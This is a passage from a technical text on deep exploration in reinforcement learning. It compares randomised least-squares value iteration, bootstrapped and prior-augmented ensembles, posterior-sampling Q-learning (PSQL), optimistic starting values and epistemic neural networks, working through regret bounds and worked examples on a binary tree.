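The result has the same mean, $\sum_i y_i/(n+1)$, and variance, $\beta/(n+1)$, as the posterior. Fitting noisy data once therefore draws one posterior sample, and Osband and colleagues show that this holds for Bayesian linear regression in general.

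For action values, the equivalence is only an analogy. Russo points out that a value function does not specify how likely any observation is, so there is no likelihood to use in Bayes' rule. RLSVI also never samples transition probabilities, so its reward noise has to cover uncertainty about transitions as well as rewards.

That substitution can work well. Successor Uncertainties stopped trying a risky action after a single failure because every reward was known. With $\beta = 1$, RLSVI still adds noise of variance 1/2 to the risky action's estimated value of 0. If the safe action's value of 0.4 is known, RLSVI tries the risky action again in about 29% of episodes, compared with 36% for PSRL.

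RLSVI uses bootstrapped targets, but the next value in each target is itself a random draw. In the two-state example from the previous section, where one transition has noise variance 0.1, a fixed target gave the first value a variance of only 0.09. RLSVI gives it a variance of 0.92, because most of the uncertainty about the second value carries over. The difference between the two values has a variance of 0.10, so the draws remain consistent with the observed transition. Bayesian Deep Q-Networks, which use fixed targets, failed to solve the deep-sea problem in tests reported in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026).

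### How independent noise produces correlated values

The sampled action values are correlated even though the noise terms are independent, because noise added to a later reward also changes the value of every earlier action that leads to it.

In the binary tree with three decision states, suppose the agent knows the transitions, every estimated reward is zero, and each of the six rewards gets independent noise with variance 1. Writing $w^U_k$ and $w^D_k$ for the noise on UP and DOWN in $s_k$, the sampled values of UP are

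$$\tilde Q(s_4,\text{UP}) = w^U_4, \qquad \tilde Q(s_2,\text{UP}) = w^U_2 + \max(w^U_4, w^D_4),$$

$$\tilde Q(s_0,\text{UP}) = w^U_0 + \max\big(\tilde Q(s_2,\text{UP}),\, w^D_2\big).$$

The value of DOWN is just its own noise. The larger of two independent standard normal variables has mean $1/\sqrt\pi$, or about 0.56, so UP in $s_2$ has an average advantage of 0.56 over DOWN. In $s_0$ the average advantage is 0.97. An agent that evaluates the uniform policy gets no such advantage, because it averages $w^U_4$ and $w^D_4$ instead of taking the larger, and their average has mean zero.

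The next table compares RLSVI with Successor Uncertainties, which samples values for a uniform reference policy. As before, "known" rewards are zero and have no noise.

| Rewards the agent knows | Full path, uniform reference policy | Full path, RLSVI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.236 |
| Both in $s_0$ | 0.141 | 0.276 |
| Both in $s_0$ and both in $s_2$ | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| All except UP in $s_4$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

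In the first row, most of RLSVI's improvement over 0.125 comes from the higher means. The agent chooses UP in 71% of draws in $s_0$, 63% in $s_2$ and 50% in $s_4$. If these choices were independent, it would complete the path with probability 0.225, close to RLSVI's 0.236. The correlations matter more once the agent knows the early rewards. In the third row, independent choices with the same probabilities would complete the path with probability only 0.28.

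UP has an advantage because it leads to further choices, and the maximum makes choices look valuable when their rewards are uncertain, even without evidence that a reward lies that way. PSRL would behave identically in this example, because with known transitions RLSVI is PSRL with independent normal beliefs about rewards. The same effect would delay the discovery of a reward on a short branch. On the deep-sea grid, every episode has the same length, so the maximum raises the values of left and right by similar amounts and the agent has to rely more on correlations.

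Longer paths remain manageable. Suppose the agent knows that DOWN is worth zero in all $L$ decision states, while UP has independent noise of equal variance in each. It completes the path if the noise on the last $j$ UP moves has a positive sum for every $j$ from 1 to $L$. A standard result on random walks puts this probability at

$$\binom{2L}{L}\, 4^{-L} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi L}}.$$

For 20 states this is 12.5%, compared with at most about 1 in a million under the conditions of Proposition 1.

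If the agent can return to a state within an episode and the environment does not change from step to step, the agent should also use the same noise term at every visit. Osband and colleagues explain that with new noise in each backup, the agent would be optimistic about an action at some steps and pessimistic at others, and the two would tend to cancel. If an action is used ten times and its noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, reusing one term contributes $10\sigma$ to the standard deviation of the total, compared with about $3.2\sigma$ for ten independent terms.

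### Regret guarantees

The proof for PSRL relies on the sampled environment having the same distribution as the true one, given the history. RLSVI has no such property, so Osband and colleagues in 2014 used enough noise to make the sampled values stochastically optimistic. This means that for every convex, increasing function $u$,

$$\mathbb{E}[u(\tilde Q)] \ge \mathbb{E}[u(Q^*)],$$

given the data. On average, the sampled value of the best policy is then at least as high as its true value. The regret is therefore at most the amount by which the agent overestimates the policy it actually follows, and this shrinks as it collects data along that policy's path.

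With $S$ states per step, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes, the expected regret is at most of order $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$, up to logarithmic factors. Osband and colleagues later proved a bound of the same order with a fuller analysis. That analysis assumes a table of values, rewards of 0 or 1, and an independent Dirichlet prior for the outcome of every action at every step. It also assumes that the agent uses noise of variance $3H^2$ and sets the prior mean of every action value to $H$, the highest possible return.

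These bounds average over environments drawn from the prior. Russo was concerned that the hardest environments might be extremely rare under that prior. He proved a bound of order $H^3 S^{3/2}\sqrt{AK}$ for every environment with rewards between 0 and 1. The central step of the proof is to show that each sampled value function has at least a fixed probability of being optimistic, however much data the agent has.

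Independent noise needs a large variance to outweigh the errors in the estimates. Over $H$ steps, these errors may all point in the same direction and add up to $H$ times the error of one step, whereas independent noise terms partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum grows only as $\sqrt H$. If the best policy visits many states, averaging over them reduces the noise further. Russo's analysis therefore uses a noise variance about $SH/2$ times the square of the error that the noise has to outweigh.

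Large noise can also push sampled values far beyond any possible return. *Improved Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration* (Agrawal, Chen and Jiang, 2020) prevents this by giving each action the highest possible value until the agent has tried it often enough. This change removes a factor of $\sqrt{HS}$ from the regret bound, which holds with high probability instead of only on average.

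Xiong, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Optimal Randomized Exploration for Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, removed the cancellation with an agent that draws a single standard normal number $z$ per episode and adds $\sigma_h(s,a)\,z$ to every estimate. All uncertain actions then look better than their estimates when $z$ is positive and worse when it is negative. In the tree with equal noise on all rewards, the agent completes the path with probability 1/4 for any length above one, if it breaks the tie in the last state at random.

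Xiong and colleagues also scale the noise by how much the values of the possible next states differ, much as Zhou and colleagues did to tighten the uncertainty Bellman equation. The resulting bound matches the best possible rate, which Goo and Hong proved for PSRL in 2026. In simulations of the deep-sea problem, the single-seed agent did much better than ordinary RLSVI.

| Analysis | Noise | Guarantee | Order of the regret bound |
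|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues | Independent | Average over a Dirichlet prior | $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$ |
| Russo | Independent | Every environment, on average over runs | $H^3S^{3/2}\sqrt{AK}$ |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Independent, with clipped values | Every environment, with high probability | $H^{5/2}S\sqrt{AK}$ |
| Xiong and colleagues | One seed per episode | Every environment, with high probability | $H^{3/2}\sqrt{SAK}$ |

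The single seed describes the agent's uncertainty poorly, since it treats all the estimates as wrong in the same direction. It improves the guarantee because it makes all the estimates optimistic at once in a sizable fraction of episodes. The guarantee's optimal rate applies only once the total number of steps exceeds roughly $H^6S^3A$, which is two billion for a problem with ten steps per episode, ten states and two actions.

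It is an open question whether so much extra noise is necessary in general. *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)* (2025) proves that Thompson sampling with no added noise can achieve the best possible dependence on dimension in linear bandits when the action set is smooth and strongly convex. The result does not carry over directly to RLSVI, because bandits have no transitions and a finite set of actions does not meet that condition.

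These bounds apply only to the tabular setting. For linear features, Agrawal and colleagues cite a bound by Zanette and colleagues of order $H^2d^2\sqrt{T}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $T$ is the total number of steps. When each state-action pair has its own feature, this bound is much looser than the tabular bounds. None of these analyses covers neural networks.

### From fresh noise to an ensemble

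Refitting a neural network to newly perturbed data before every episode takes too much computation. Osband and colleagues instead train $K$ value functions in parallel and pick one at random for each episode. When the agent observes a transition, it draws $K$ noise terms, one for each value function, and permanently stores them with the transition. Each value function therefore learns from its own version of the history and can continue training from its previous weights.

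Each member also computes its own targets. For a transition with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, member $k$ trains towards

$$r + z_k + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(s',a'),$$

where $z_k$ is its stored noise. If the training succeeds, $Q_k$ is the optimal Q-function for an environment with slightly altered rewards. The dependence between action values is then present in every member, even though no one ever computes a covariance. As the agent follows one member for the whole episode, its choices in different states fit together.

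Bootstrapped DQN, the agent with several output heads described earlier, varies the data by resampling instead of adding noise. The statistical bootstrap creates a new dataset by drawing from the observed one with replacement. In an online version, each transition enters each member's dataset with probability one half. Osband and colleagues see resampling as an advantage because the designer does not have to choose a noise level and the variation can differ between states.

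However, resampling fails when all the data are the same. Before the agent in the binary tree finds the reward, it observes only zero rewards, so every resampled dataset also contains only zero rewards. The ensemble members can then differ only through their random initial weights, and training can erase those differences.

Randomised prior functions, introduced in 2018, keep the members apart. Each member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed one with random weights:

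$$Q_k(s,a) = f_{\theta_k}(s,a) + p_k(s,a).$$

Training changes only $f_{\theta_k}$, which learns to cancel $p_k$ wherever the data determine the value. Elsewhere, $p_k$ can persist. This random function plays the same role as the prior sample $\tilde\theta$ in RLSVI. Russo calls that sample essential because the first value functions would not be random without it.

Suppose the agent has learned everything about the tree except the reward for UP in $s_4$, and member $k$'s estimate for this action is still its prior value $p_k$. The member's own targets carry this value back, so its estimates for UP in $s_2$ and $s_0$ are both $\max(p_k, 0)$. An agent following any member with a positive $p_k$ therefore moves UP at every step. In a real network, training on other states may change $f_{\theta_k}$ at the untried action, so the prior may lose some of its effect before the agent tries that action.

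### Separate and shared targets

If the members share one target, this link between states disappears. Suppose the belief about $x$ has variance 1, DOWN in $s_0$ gives a known reward of 0.5, and a large ensemble forms its targets by averaging its members' next values. The average of $\max(p_k,0)$ is 0.40, so every member learns a value of 0.40 for UP in $s_0$ and chooses DOWN. The agent never discovers $x$. With separate targets, the 31% of members with $p_k$ above 0.5 would choose UP and continue to the end.

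Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, studied the same choice in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot explore. Such an agent usually prefers low estimates for uncertain actions, since it has no chance to correct an overestimate. Both methods in their analysis use the ensemble's mean minus its standard deviation as the final estimate, but they train the members differently. With independent targets, member $i$ trains towards

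$$y_i = r + \gamma\, Q_i(s',\pi(s')),$$

and with shared targets, all members train towards

$$y = r + \gamma\big(\operatorname{mean}_i Q_i(s',\pi(s')) - \operatorname{sd}_i Q_i(s',\pi(s'))\big).$$

An ensemble is "independent" here if its members do not affect one another's targets. The action values within each member still depend on one another, whereas a factorised posterior treats them as independent.

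Their theorem concerns infinitely wide neural networks, whose training has an exact mathematical description. Let $C$ be the matrix that describes how much raising the target of one transition changes the prediction for the next state-action pair of another. Let $\delta_i$ be the random part of member $i$'s initial predictions for the next pairs that a single round of fitting does not remove, and let $B = I + \gamma C + \gamma^2C^2 + \cdots$. Once training has converged, the two methods have the same average estimate without pessimism, and they subtract these penalties from it:

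$$\text{independent: } \operatorname{sd}_i(B\delta_i), \qquad \text{shared: } B\,\operatorname{sd}_i(\delta_i).$$

The independent method passes the errors back and then measures their spread, so its penalty can never be negative. The shared method measures the spread at each pair and then passes the standard deviations back. When all entries of $C$ are positive, this is much like adding up standard deviations along a path, which overstates the total spread if the errors are independent. But entries of $C$ can be negative, because a network that raises its prediction at one pair may lower it at another.

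An example with two transitions shows the problem. Let $\gamma = 0.5$, let the errors be independent with standard deviations 0.1 and 1, and let raising the second target by 1 lower the first prediction by 1, with no other effects. The shared penalty for the first pair is $0.1 - 0.5 = -0.4$. Subtracting it raises the estimate by 0.4, so an agent meant to be pessimistic becomes optimistic. The independent penalty is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.5^2}$, or about 0.51.

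Ghasemipour and colleagues also looked for such cases in random linear problems, each with 25 transitions. In 221 of 1,000 simulations, the shared penalty had the wrong sign for at least one next pair.

They then compared the methods on a continuous chain, where states are numbers from −1 to 1 and the policy always moves 0.1 to the right, towards a reward. They removed all data between −0.33 and 0.33. An agent should be unsure about any state from which the policy passes through this gap, and fairly sure about states to the right of the gap. The independent ensemble's uncertainty followed this pattern. But two methods with shared targets, one using the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation and the other using the minimum across members, gave lower bounds that approximated the independent ensemble's quite well. The experiment therefore supports independent targets but doesn't show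 that shared ones fail.

The chain also showed a limit of the theorem. As the networks became wider under the theorem's assumptions, their disagreement almost vanished, even where data were missing. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest this happened because infinitely wide networks of this type do not learn features from data. Very wide networks that were scaled differently, so that they could learn features, kept the expected pattern.

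The larger differences appeared on benchmarks. In the ant-maze tasks, a simulated four-legged robot must learn to cross a maze from data on other journeys, and it is rewarded only at the destination. On the two datasets for the large maze, Ghasemipour and colleagues' method, which uses independent targets, far outscored IQL, the best earlier method they cite.

| Large-maze dataset | IQL | Independent targets, 4 networks | Independent targets, 64 networks |
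|---|---|---|---|
| Play | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Diverse | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Both shared methods failed on the maze tasks with either four or 64 networks, although their code differed from the independent version by only two lines. On simpler locomotion tasks with four networks, subtracting the standard deviation in a shared target did worse than using no ensemble, while the shared minimum did as well as independent targets. With 64 networks, the shared minimum became much worse on 7 of 12 datasets.

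The benchmarks do not show which error caused these failures. A shared penalty enters every backup, so it can accumulate and make the agent far too pessimistic, the opposite of the theorem's failure case. The experiments are also only indirect evidence about exploration, since an offline agent needs only a reliable lower bound for each action value and never acts on one randomly chosen member. Still, they show that a small change in the targets can ruin an ensemble's uncertainty estimates.

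### Size, cost and diversity

RLSVI draws new noise for every episode, but an ensemble has only $K$ value functions to choose from. Suppose a safe action has a known value two standard deviations above the mean value of an untried action. A posterior-sampling agent would try the uncertain action in about 2.3% of episodes. An ensemble tries it only if at least one member's value is high enough. The chance that no member's value is high enough is 79% with ten members and still 10% with 100. In that case, the agent never tries the action unless further training changes the members' values.

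An agent therefore needs more ensemble members when the necessary hypothesis is less likely. In the tree with one unknown reward, each member has a one-in-two chance of heading for the reward, so the chance that none of ten does is only 1 in 1,024. Ghasemipour and colleagues similarly found that the effect of ensemble size depended on the task. Scores in the large mazes rose as the ensemble grew to 64 networks, while locomotion scores hardly changed between 4 and 64.

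Larger ensembles train more slowly. On one graphics processor, training ran at 64% of single-network speed with 4 separate networks and at 11% with 64. An ensemble of 64 output heads on one shared network ran at 88%, but it and two other designs that use less computation failed on the maze tasks with most settings. Ensembles can also need more training, as Bootstrapped DQN did on the binary tree.

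Adding members can also make each one worse. If ten members take turns to act, each generates only a tenth of the data. The rest comes from actions that other members chose and that it often would not have taken itself. Osband and colleagues had warned that such data can make value learning unstable. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) found that individual members of a diverse, data-sharing ensemble can perform much worse than an agent trained alone.

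The obvious remedies, storing more past data or using fewer members, either failed to help consistently or lost the benefits of the ensemble. Lin and colleagues had more success in both discrete and continuous control tasks with a method that changes how the members learn their internal representations. Their finding complicates comparisons between exploration methods, because an ensemble may find a reward sooner but learn to exploit it more slowly.

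Disagreement between networks is also useless for deep exploration if it disappears too soon. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this argument about networks that learn to predict random functions without bootstrapped targets. In the binary tree, such a network's error for UP in $s_0$ would shrink to almost nothing once the agent had tried that action many times, even if the agent had never moved UP in $s_4$.

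The 2026 paper instead trains an ensemble of value functions on artificial rewards, chosen so that each member's correct value function is a random function. A member can predict the value of UP in $s_0$ correctly only once its predictions for later states are correct, so its error lasts about as long as the agent remains ignorant of what follows. The agent adds these errors to its action values as bonuses, which also makes untried actions attractive. This is optimism rather than posterior sampling, and the agent uses the ensemble only to compute one bonus per action.

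## When independent posteriors explore efficiently

Proposition 1 applies only while the posteriors for all the actions in a state have the same centre. An agent can therefore sample action values independently and still explore well if it raises the means of actions that lead to unfamiliar states. *Q-Learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati, 2026) analyses such an agent and proves a near-optimal regret bound for tabular problems.

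### Independent beliefs with optimistic targets

Their method, PSQL, is a form of Q-learning for episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. It stores a mean $\hat Q_h(s,a)$ and a visit count $n$ for every state-action pair at every step $h$. All the means start at $H$, the highest possible return. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. Draw one value for each action in the current state from a normal distribution with mean $\hat Q_h(s,a)$ and variance
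$$\sigma_n^2 = \frac{64H^3}{n+1}\log\frac{KH}{\delta},$$
where $K$ is the number of episodes and $\delta$ is a small failure probability.
2. Take the action with the highest draw, and observe the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
3. In $s'$, find the action with the highest mean plus one standard deviation. Draw $J$ values for that action alone, and call the largest of them $\bar V$.
4. Add one to the visit count of the action just taken, and move its mean towards the target $r + \bar V$:
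$$\hat Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_n)\,\hat Q_h(s,a) + \alpha_n (r + \bar V), \qquad \alpha_n = \frac{H+1}{H+n}.$$

At the last step of an episode, the target is the reward alone. The number of draws $J$ grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. For ten states, two actions, ten steps, 10,000 episodes and a failure probability of 1%, $J$ is about 500.

All the draws are independent, and each step of the episode has its own table entries, so drawing new values at every step does no harm here.

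The optimistic targets are the main difference from Bayesian Q-learning, but the learning rate matters too. If every target were an unbiased measurement of the action value, Bayes' rule would give a rate of $1/n$, a plain average of all the targets so far. But early targets rely on poor estimates of the next state's value. The rate $(H+1)/(H+n)$, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2018, gives them much less weight. With $H = 10$ and 100 visits, the first 50 targets together have less than 0.1% of the weight, compared with 50% in a plain average.

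Agrawal and colleagues derive this rate by adding an entropy term to Bayesian inference. Each new target counts as $H+1$ observations, and the entropy term then widens the belief until it is equivalent to only $n$ observations in total. Forgetting also explains the factor $H^3$ in the variance. Targets can differ by about $H$, and only about $n/H$ of them still have much weight, so the variance of their average is of order $H^2/(n/H) = H^3/n$.

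### Two obstacles to a proof

The regret of an episode that starts in state $s_1$ with action $a_1$ has two parts:

$$V^* - V^{\pi} = \big(V^* - \tilde Q_1(s_1,a_1)\big) + \big(\tilde Q_1(s_1,a_1) - V^{\pi}\big),$$

where $\tilde Q_1$ is the sampled value. The first part, the optimism error, is positive if the agent's sampled value is lower than the value of the best policy. In PSRL it averages zero. Agents that add bonuses make it zero or negative with high probability. Independent normal draws provide neither guarantee.

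Suppose the agent also used a single draw in its targets, and each draw had probability $p$ of being optimistic. The value one step before the last would then be optimistic only if both its own draw and its target were, which has probability $p^2$. Over $H$ steps the probability falls to $p^H$. A normal draw is at least one standard deviation above its mean with probability 0.16. With this value of $p$ and ten steps, $p^H$ is about 1 in 100 million.

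The usual remedy is to take the largest of several draws. Agrawal and colleagues argue that doing this for every choice and every target would make errors grow in proportion to $\sqrt{J^H}$ with $J$ draws and $H$ steps, which is a factor of about 1,000 for only two draws and 20 steps. They call the argument rough, and it probably overstates the problem. The largest of $J$ normal draws typically exceeds the mean by only about $\sqrt{2\log J}$ standard deviations. Errors from taking a maximum also make later estimates more optimistic, so they do not by themselves require a larger variance.

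A more concrete difficulty appears in the earlier version of the paper, Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati (2025), *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling*. The action that supplies the target may be one the agent rarely takes. Suppose a familiar action has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.01, and a less familiar one has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.1. With one draw per action, the agent chooses the less familiar action in about 2% of visits. But the largest of 500 draws for that action averages 1.10. Targets based on the largest draw for any action would therefore be about 0.1 too high nearly every time, and the error would persist because the agent rarely takes the action that causes it.

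### How the target avoids both

PSQL takes many draws only when computing targets, and only for the action with the highest mean plus one standard deviation. In this example, that is the familiar action (1.01 against 0.90), so the agent draws 500 values for it, and the largest is 1.03 on average.

The target is also almost certain to be optimistic. Let $\hat a$ be the action that supplies it and $a^*$ the best action in $s'$. With high probability, no mean is more than one standard deviation below the true value. Any draw for $\hat a$ that is at least one standard deviation above its mean then satisfies

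$$\tilde Q(\hat a) \ge \hat Q(\hat a) + \sigma(\hat a) \ge \hat Q(a^*) + \sigma(a^*) \ge Q^*(a^*).$$

About one draw in six is this high, so the largest of several hundred draws almost certainly is too. The next value is therefore almost certainly optimistic at every step, and the probability of optimism no longer shrinks with each step.

The 2025 version drew values for the action with the highest mean and ignored the standard deviation, which left a gap in the proof. Suppose a well-known action is worth 0.4, while the best action is worth 0.7 but has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The old rule would draw values for the well-known action, all close to 0.4. The new rule compares 0.4 with 0.8 (0.3 + 0.5) and draws values for the best action instead.

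The proof must also show that the agent keeps learning about $\hat a$ or about similarly uncertain actions. A draw for $\hat a$ is more than two standard deviations above its mean with probability 2.3%, and in nearly all of these cases it exceeds the draws for every action that is much less uncertain. The agent therefore takes an action about as uncertain as $\hat a$ on at least roughly 2% of visits. This keeps the standard deviation of $\hat a$ within constant and logarithmic factors of the average standard deviation of the actions the agent takes.

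The learning rate controls how errors accumulate. An error in one target enters the estimates for the previous step with a total weight of at most $1 + 1/H$, summed over all later visits. Over $H$ steps, these weights multiply to at most $(1+1/H)^H$, which is less than 2.72. With a plain average, the total weight would grow with the logarithm of the number of visits, and multiplying $H$ such factors could make the bound exponential in $H$.

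The remaining errors are proportional to $\sqrt{H^3/n}$ at each visit. Summed over $K$ episodes, they come to about $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ for each step of the episode. With $H$ steps and $T = HK$ steps of experience in total, the regret is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{H^3SAK} = H^2\sqrt{SAT},$$

up to logarithmic factors. This holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ in every environment, so it does not require the independent posteriors to be accurate beliefs.

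### Where the dependence between states goes

Before the first episode, all the means are $H$ and all the variances are equal, so Proposition 1 applies in full. In a binary tree with $L$ decision states, PSQL completes the path in that episode with probability exactly $2^{-L}$. Its means then begin to separate. The learning rate is 1 at the first visit, so the first target replaces the starting value.

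In the running example, suppose the agent has tried each action in $s_0$ once. DOWN ended the episode, so its mean is now 0. UP led to $s_2$, where both actions were untried. If an untried action has standard deviation $\sigma_0$, the largest of 500 draws averages about $3\sigma_0$ above the starting value, and this becomes the mean of UP in $s_0$. Each of the two values in $s_0$ now has standard deviation $\sigma_0/\sqrt2$, so the difference between their draws has standard deviation $\sigma_0$. The agent therefore chooses UP in more than 99% of draws.

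The same happens in $s_2$, because UP there leads to the unfamiliar state $s_4$. The choice stays close to a coin toss for a long time only in $s_4$, the last decision state, because no later uncertainty can raise the target. This one choice reduces the probability of going UP in every state by a factor of about one half, which does little harm. As the agent becomes familiar with the later states, the targets fall and the advantage of UP shrinks.

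PSQL does not propagate uncertainty as Janz and colleagues define it, because the variance of an action value depends on how often the agent has tried that action, not on what follows it. Uncertainty about later states instead raises the mean of the action that leads to them. O'Donoghue and colleagues' agent propagated uncertainty back through the variances and learned its means from ordinary targets, so on the tree its means could all stay at zero until it found a reward.

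### What an upper bound needs

An upper-confidence agent goes further and makes its choices optimistic too. In each state, it takes the action with the highest value of

$$\hat Q(s,a) + c\,\sigma(s,a),$$

where $c$ sets the size of the bonus. As Janz and colleagues note, such an agent relies only on means and variances. With the exact variances of the running example, it completes the path in its first episode, just as a myopic-VPI agent would.

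The agent can ignore the covariance between action values because it never combines separate random draws. Its guarantee requires only that every upper estimate is at least as high as the true value, even if no single environment could produce all the estimates. The regret of an episode is then at most the difference between the upper estimate for the first action and the return of the agent's policy.

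The probability that at least one estimate is too low is at most the sum of the probabilities that each one is, whatever the correlations. Suppose the agent has normal beliefs about 1,000 action values. An upper bound 2.3 standard deviations above the mean covers one value with probability 99%, and bounds 4.3 standard deviations above the mean cover all 1,000 at once with at least that probability. Ignoring the covariances therefore less than doubles the bonuses here, but it can make independent sampling exponentially slow.

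The variances must still describe long-term values. Computing them exactly requires information about covariances, as Luis and colleagues showed with their recursion, but an optimistic agent needs only an upper bound. Q-learning with bonuses uses a simpler method. It adds a bonus at every update, and the bootstrapped targets carry these bonuses back to earlier states.

Optimistic algorithms explore too much when many estimates are uncertain, because they treat all of them as too low at once. In *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, Osband and Van Roy (2016) proved a bound of order $H\sqrt{SAT}$ on PSRL's regret, averaged over its prior. The best earlier bound of this kind was $HS\sqrt{AT}$.

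### Comparing the guarantees

Q-learning methods that use bonuses still have the best worst-case bounds. Jin and colleagues proved the first near-optimal bound in 2018, and Li and colleagues matched the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, in 2021.

Two other methods explore by sampling. *Model-free Posterior Sampling via Learning Rate Randomization* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) uses random learning rates instead of bonuses, which makes the estimate a randomly weighted average of past targets. According to Agrawal and colleagues, the weights come from a Dirichlet posterior over transition probabilities, so this method starts with a posterior over where actions lead, whereas PSQL starts with one over values. *Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning* (Wang, Xu and Chi, 2026) presents a variant that updates its policy at every step, because waiting for the end of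 a longer stage slows learning.

| Method | How it explores | Order of the regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Bonuses | $H^{3/2}\sqrt{SAT}$ |
| Li and colleagues | Bonuses | $H\sqrt{SAT}$ |
| Tiapkin and colleagues | Random learning rates | $H^2\sqrt{SAT}$ |
| Wang and colleagues | Sampling, with updates at every step | $H^2\sqrt{SAT}$ |
| PSQL | Independent normal draws | $H^2\sqrt{SAT}$ |
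| Lower bound for any method | | $H\sqrt{SAT}$ |

PSQL's regret bound is looser than the best possible by a factor of $H$, but it grows only with the square root of the number of states, which is better than the worst-case bounds for randomised least-squares value iteration with independent noise. Agrawal and colleagues also sketch a more complicated version whose noise depends on how much the values of the next states vary. This would reduce the bound by a factor of $\sqrt H$.

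These bounds are informative only over long runs. Regret cannot exceed $T$, because rewards are at most 1 per step. With ten states, two actions and ten steps per episode, the upper bound $H^2\sqrt{SAT}$ is smaller than $T$ only after 200,000 steps, even ignoring constants and logarithms. The lower bound falls below $T$ after 2,000 steps.

### Experiments and the single-draw version

Agrawal and colleagues tested PSQL alongside a simpler version, PSQL*, which replaces the optimistic target with

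$$r + \max_{a'} \tilde Q_{h+1}(s',a'),$$

using one draw for each next action. They compared these with Jin and colleagues' optimistic Q-learning, randomised least-squares value iteration and random learning rates.

One environment was a chain, with the goal between 7 and 14 moves from the start. Each move went in the intended direction with probability between 70% and 95%, and otherwise in the opposite direction. The other environment was a 4 × 4 grid with holes that ended the episode without a reward. Moves in the grid went in the intended direction only a third of the time and sideways otherwise. Episodes lasted up to 32 steps, and the agent earned more for reaching the goal sooner. Each result is an average over ten random versions of the environment.

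PSQL* had the lowest regret and varied least between runs. PSQL did worse than PSQL*, probably because its optimistic targets caused extra exploration, but it still clearly outperformed optimistic Q-learning. Of the two, only PSQL has a known regret bound, and Agrawal and colleagues expect that proving one for PSQL* would require significantly new techniques. The shrinking probability $p^H$ is an obstacle to their proof, but these results give no sign that it makes the algorithm fail. Taking the highest draw among several next actions also gives PSQL* some optimism that the simple calculation of $p^H$ leaves out.

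The experiments provide little evidence about the theorem itself. With ten steps per episode, 10,000 episodes and a failure probability of 1%, the theorem's standard deviation for an untried action is about 1,000, although no return can exceed 10. The experiments used a standard deviation of only 0.14 times the highest possible return. Agrawal and colleagues tuned the noise or bonuses in the same two environments, and all the methods were sensitive to these settings.

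The tasks were also fairly easy to explore. Even in the longest chain, an agent moving at random would reach the goal in about one episode in 50. The results support independent sampling as a practical method for small problems, but they do not show whether it can find a reward at the end of a long path that allows few mistakes.

### Optimistic starting values

When the noise is this small, exploration depends largely on the starting values. Suppose PSQL* explores the binary tree with every mean starting at 1, the highest possible return, and a standard deviation of 0.14, as in the experiments. The first time it moves DOWN in a state, the episode ends and the mean of DOWN falls to 0. UP still has a mean of about 1, so in later episodes the agent chooses DOWN there less than once in a million visits. It therefore makes at most about one mistake in each decision state. With 20 decision states,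 it almost certainly finds the reward within 21 episodes. If the means stayed equal, it would need about a million episodes on average.

The agent with the joint posterior in the running example needed only two episodes on average, but it already knew DOWN was worth nothing. An optimistic agent has to find this out separately for every action. If wrong moves led to more unexplored states instead of ending the episode, the optimistic agent would have to explore those states too.

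Starting values also don't protect against an unlucky result once an action has been tried. In the earlier choice between a safe action worth 0.4 and a risky one, the risky action's mean falls to 0 when its first try fails. With a standard deviation of 0.14, the agent then tries it again only about once in 430 episodes. The much larger noise in the theorem prevents such long delays, but slows learning everywhere else.

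Janz and colleagues anticipated the objection that optimistic starting values would get around Proposition 1. Their reply concerns neural networks. In a table, an action keeps its starting value until the agent tries it, but a network shares weights between actions and states, so training on familiar actions can also lower its estimates for untried ones. Janz and colleagues add that estimates for different state-action pairs can change together, and that most deep exploration methods of the time did not use optimistic starting values.

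A linear model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the value of an action is $\phi^\top w$, with feature vectors of length 1, and the initial weights give both UP and DOWN a value of 1. The agent tries DOWN and trains by gradient descent until its value is 0, which subtracts DOWN's feature vector from the weights. The value of UP becomes

$$1 - \phi_{\text{UP}}^\top \phi_{\text{DOWN}}.$$

If the two vectors are orthogonal, as in a table, UP keeps its value of 1. If their inner product is 0.9, the value of UP falls to 0.1, although the agent has never tried it. With independent noise of standard deviation 0.14 on each value, the agent then chooses UP in only 69% of draws. If it had the same chance of choosing correctly in each of 20 decision states, it would complete the path in about 1 episode in 1,600. With a table, it would complete the path in almost every episode.

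## Joint uncertainty in deep value networks

Optimistic starting values fade in a neural network because training on familiar actions also changes the estimates for untried ones. A deep agent therefore needs another way to stay uncertain about what it has not tried. An ensemble can do this, but it needs a separate network for each hypothesis. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes an alternative that requires less computation by using a single network with a random extra input.

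### One index, one function

A conventional network computes an output $f_\theta(x)$ from an input $x$. An epistemic neural network also takes an epistemic index $z$, drawn at random from a fixed distribution such as a standard normal, and computes $f_\theta(x,z)$. Each index selects one complete function, and disagreement between these functions represents uncertainty that more data could reduce. Ensembles fit this description, with the member's number as the index, and so does any method that keeps a distribution over a network's weights.

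In the running example, one normally distributed index is enough:

$$Q(s_4,\text{UP},z) = \sqrt v\, z, \qquad Q(s_2,\text{UP},z) = \tfrac12\sqrt v\, z, \qquad Q(s_0,\text{UP},z) = \tfrac14\sqrt v\, z.$$

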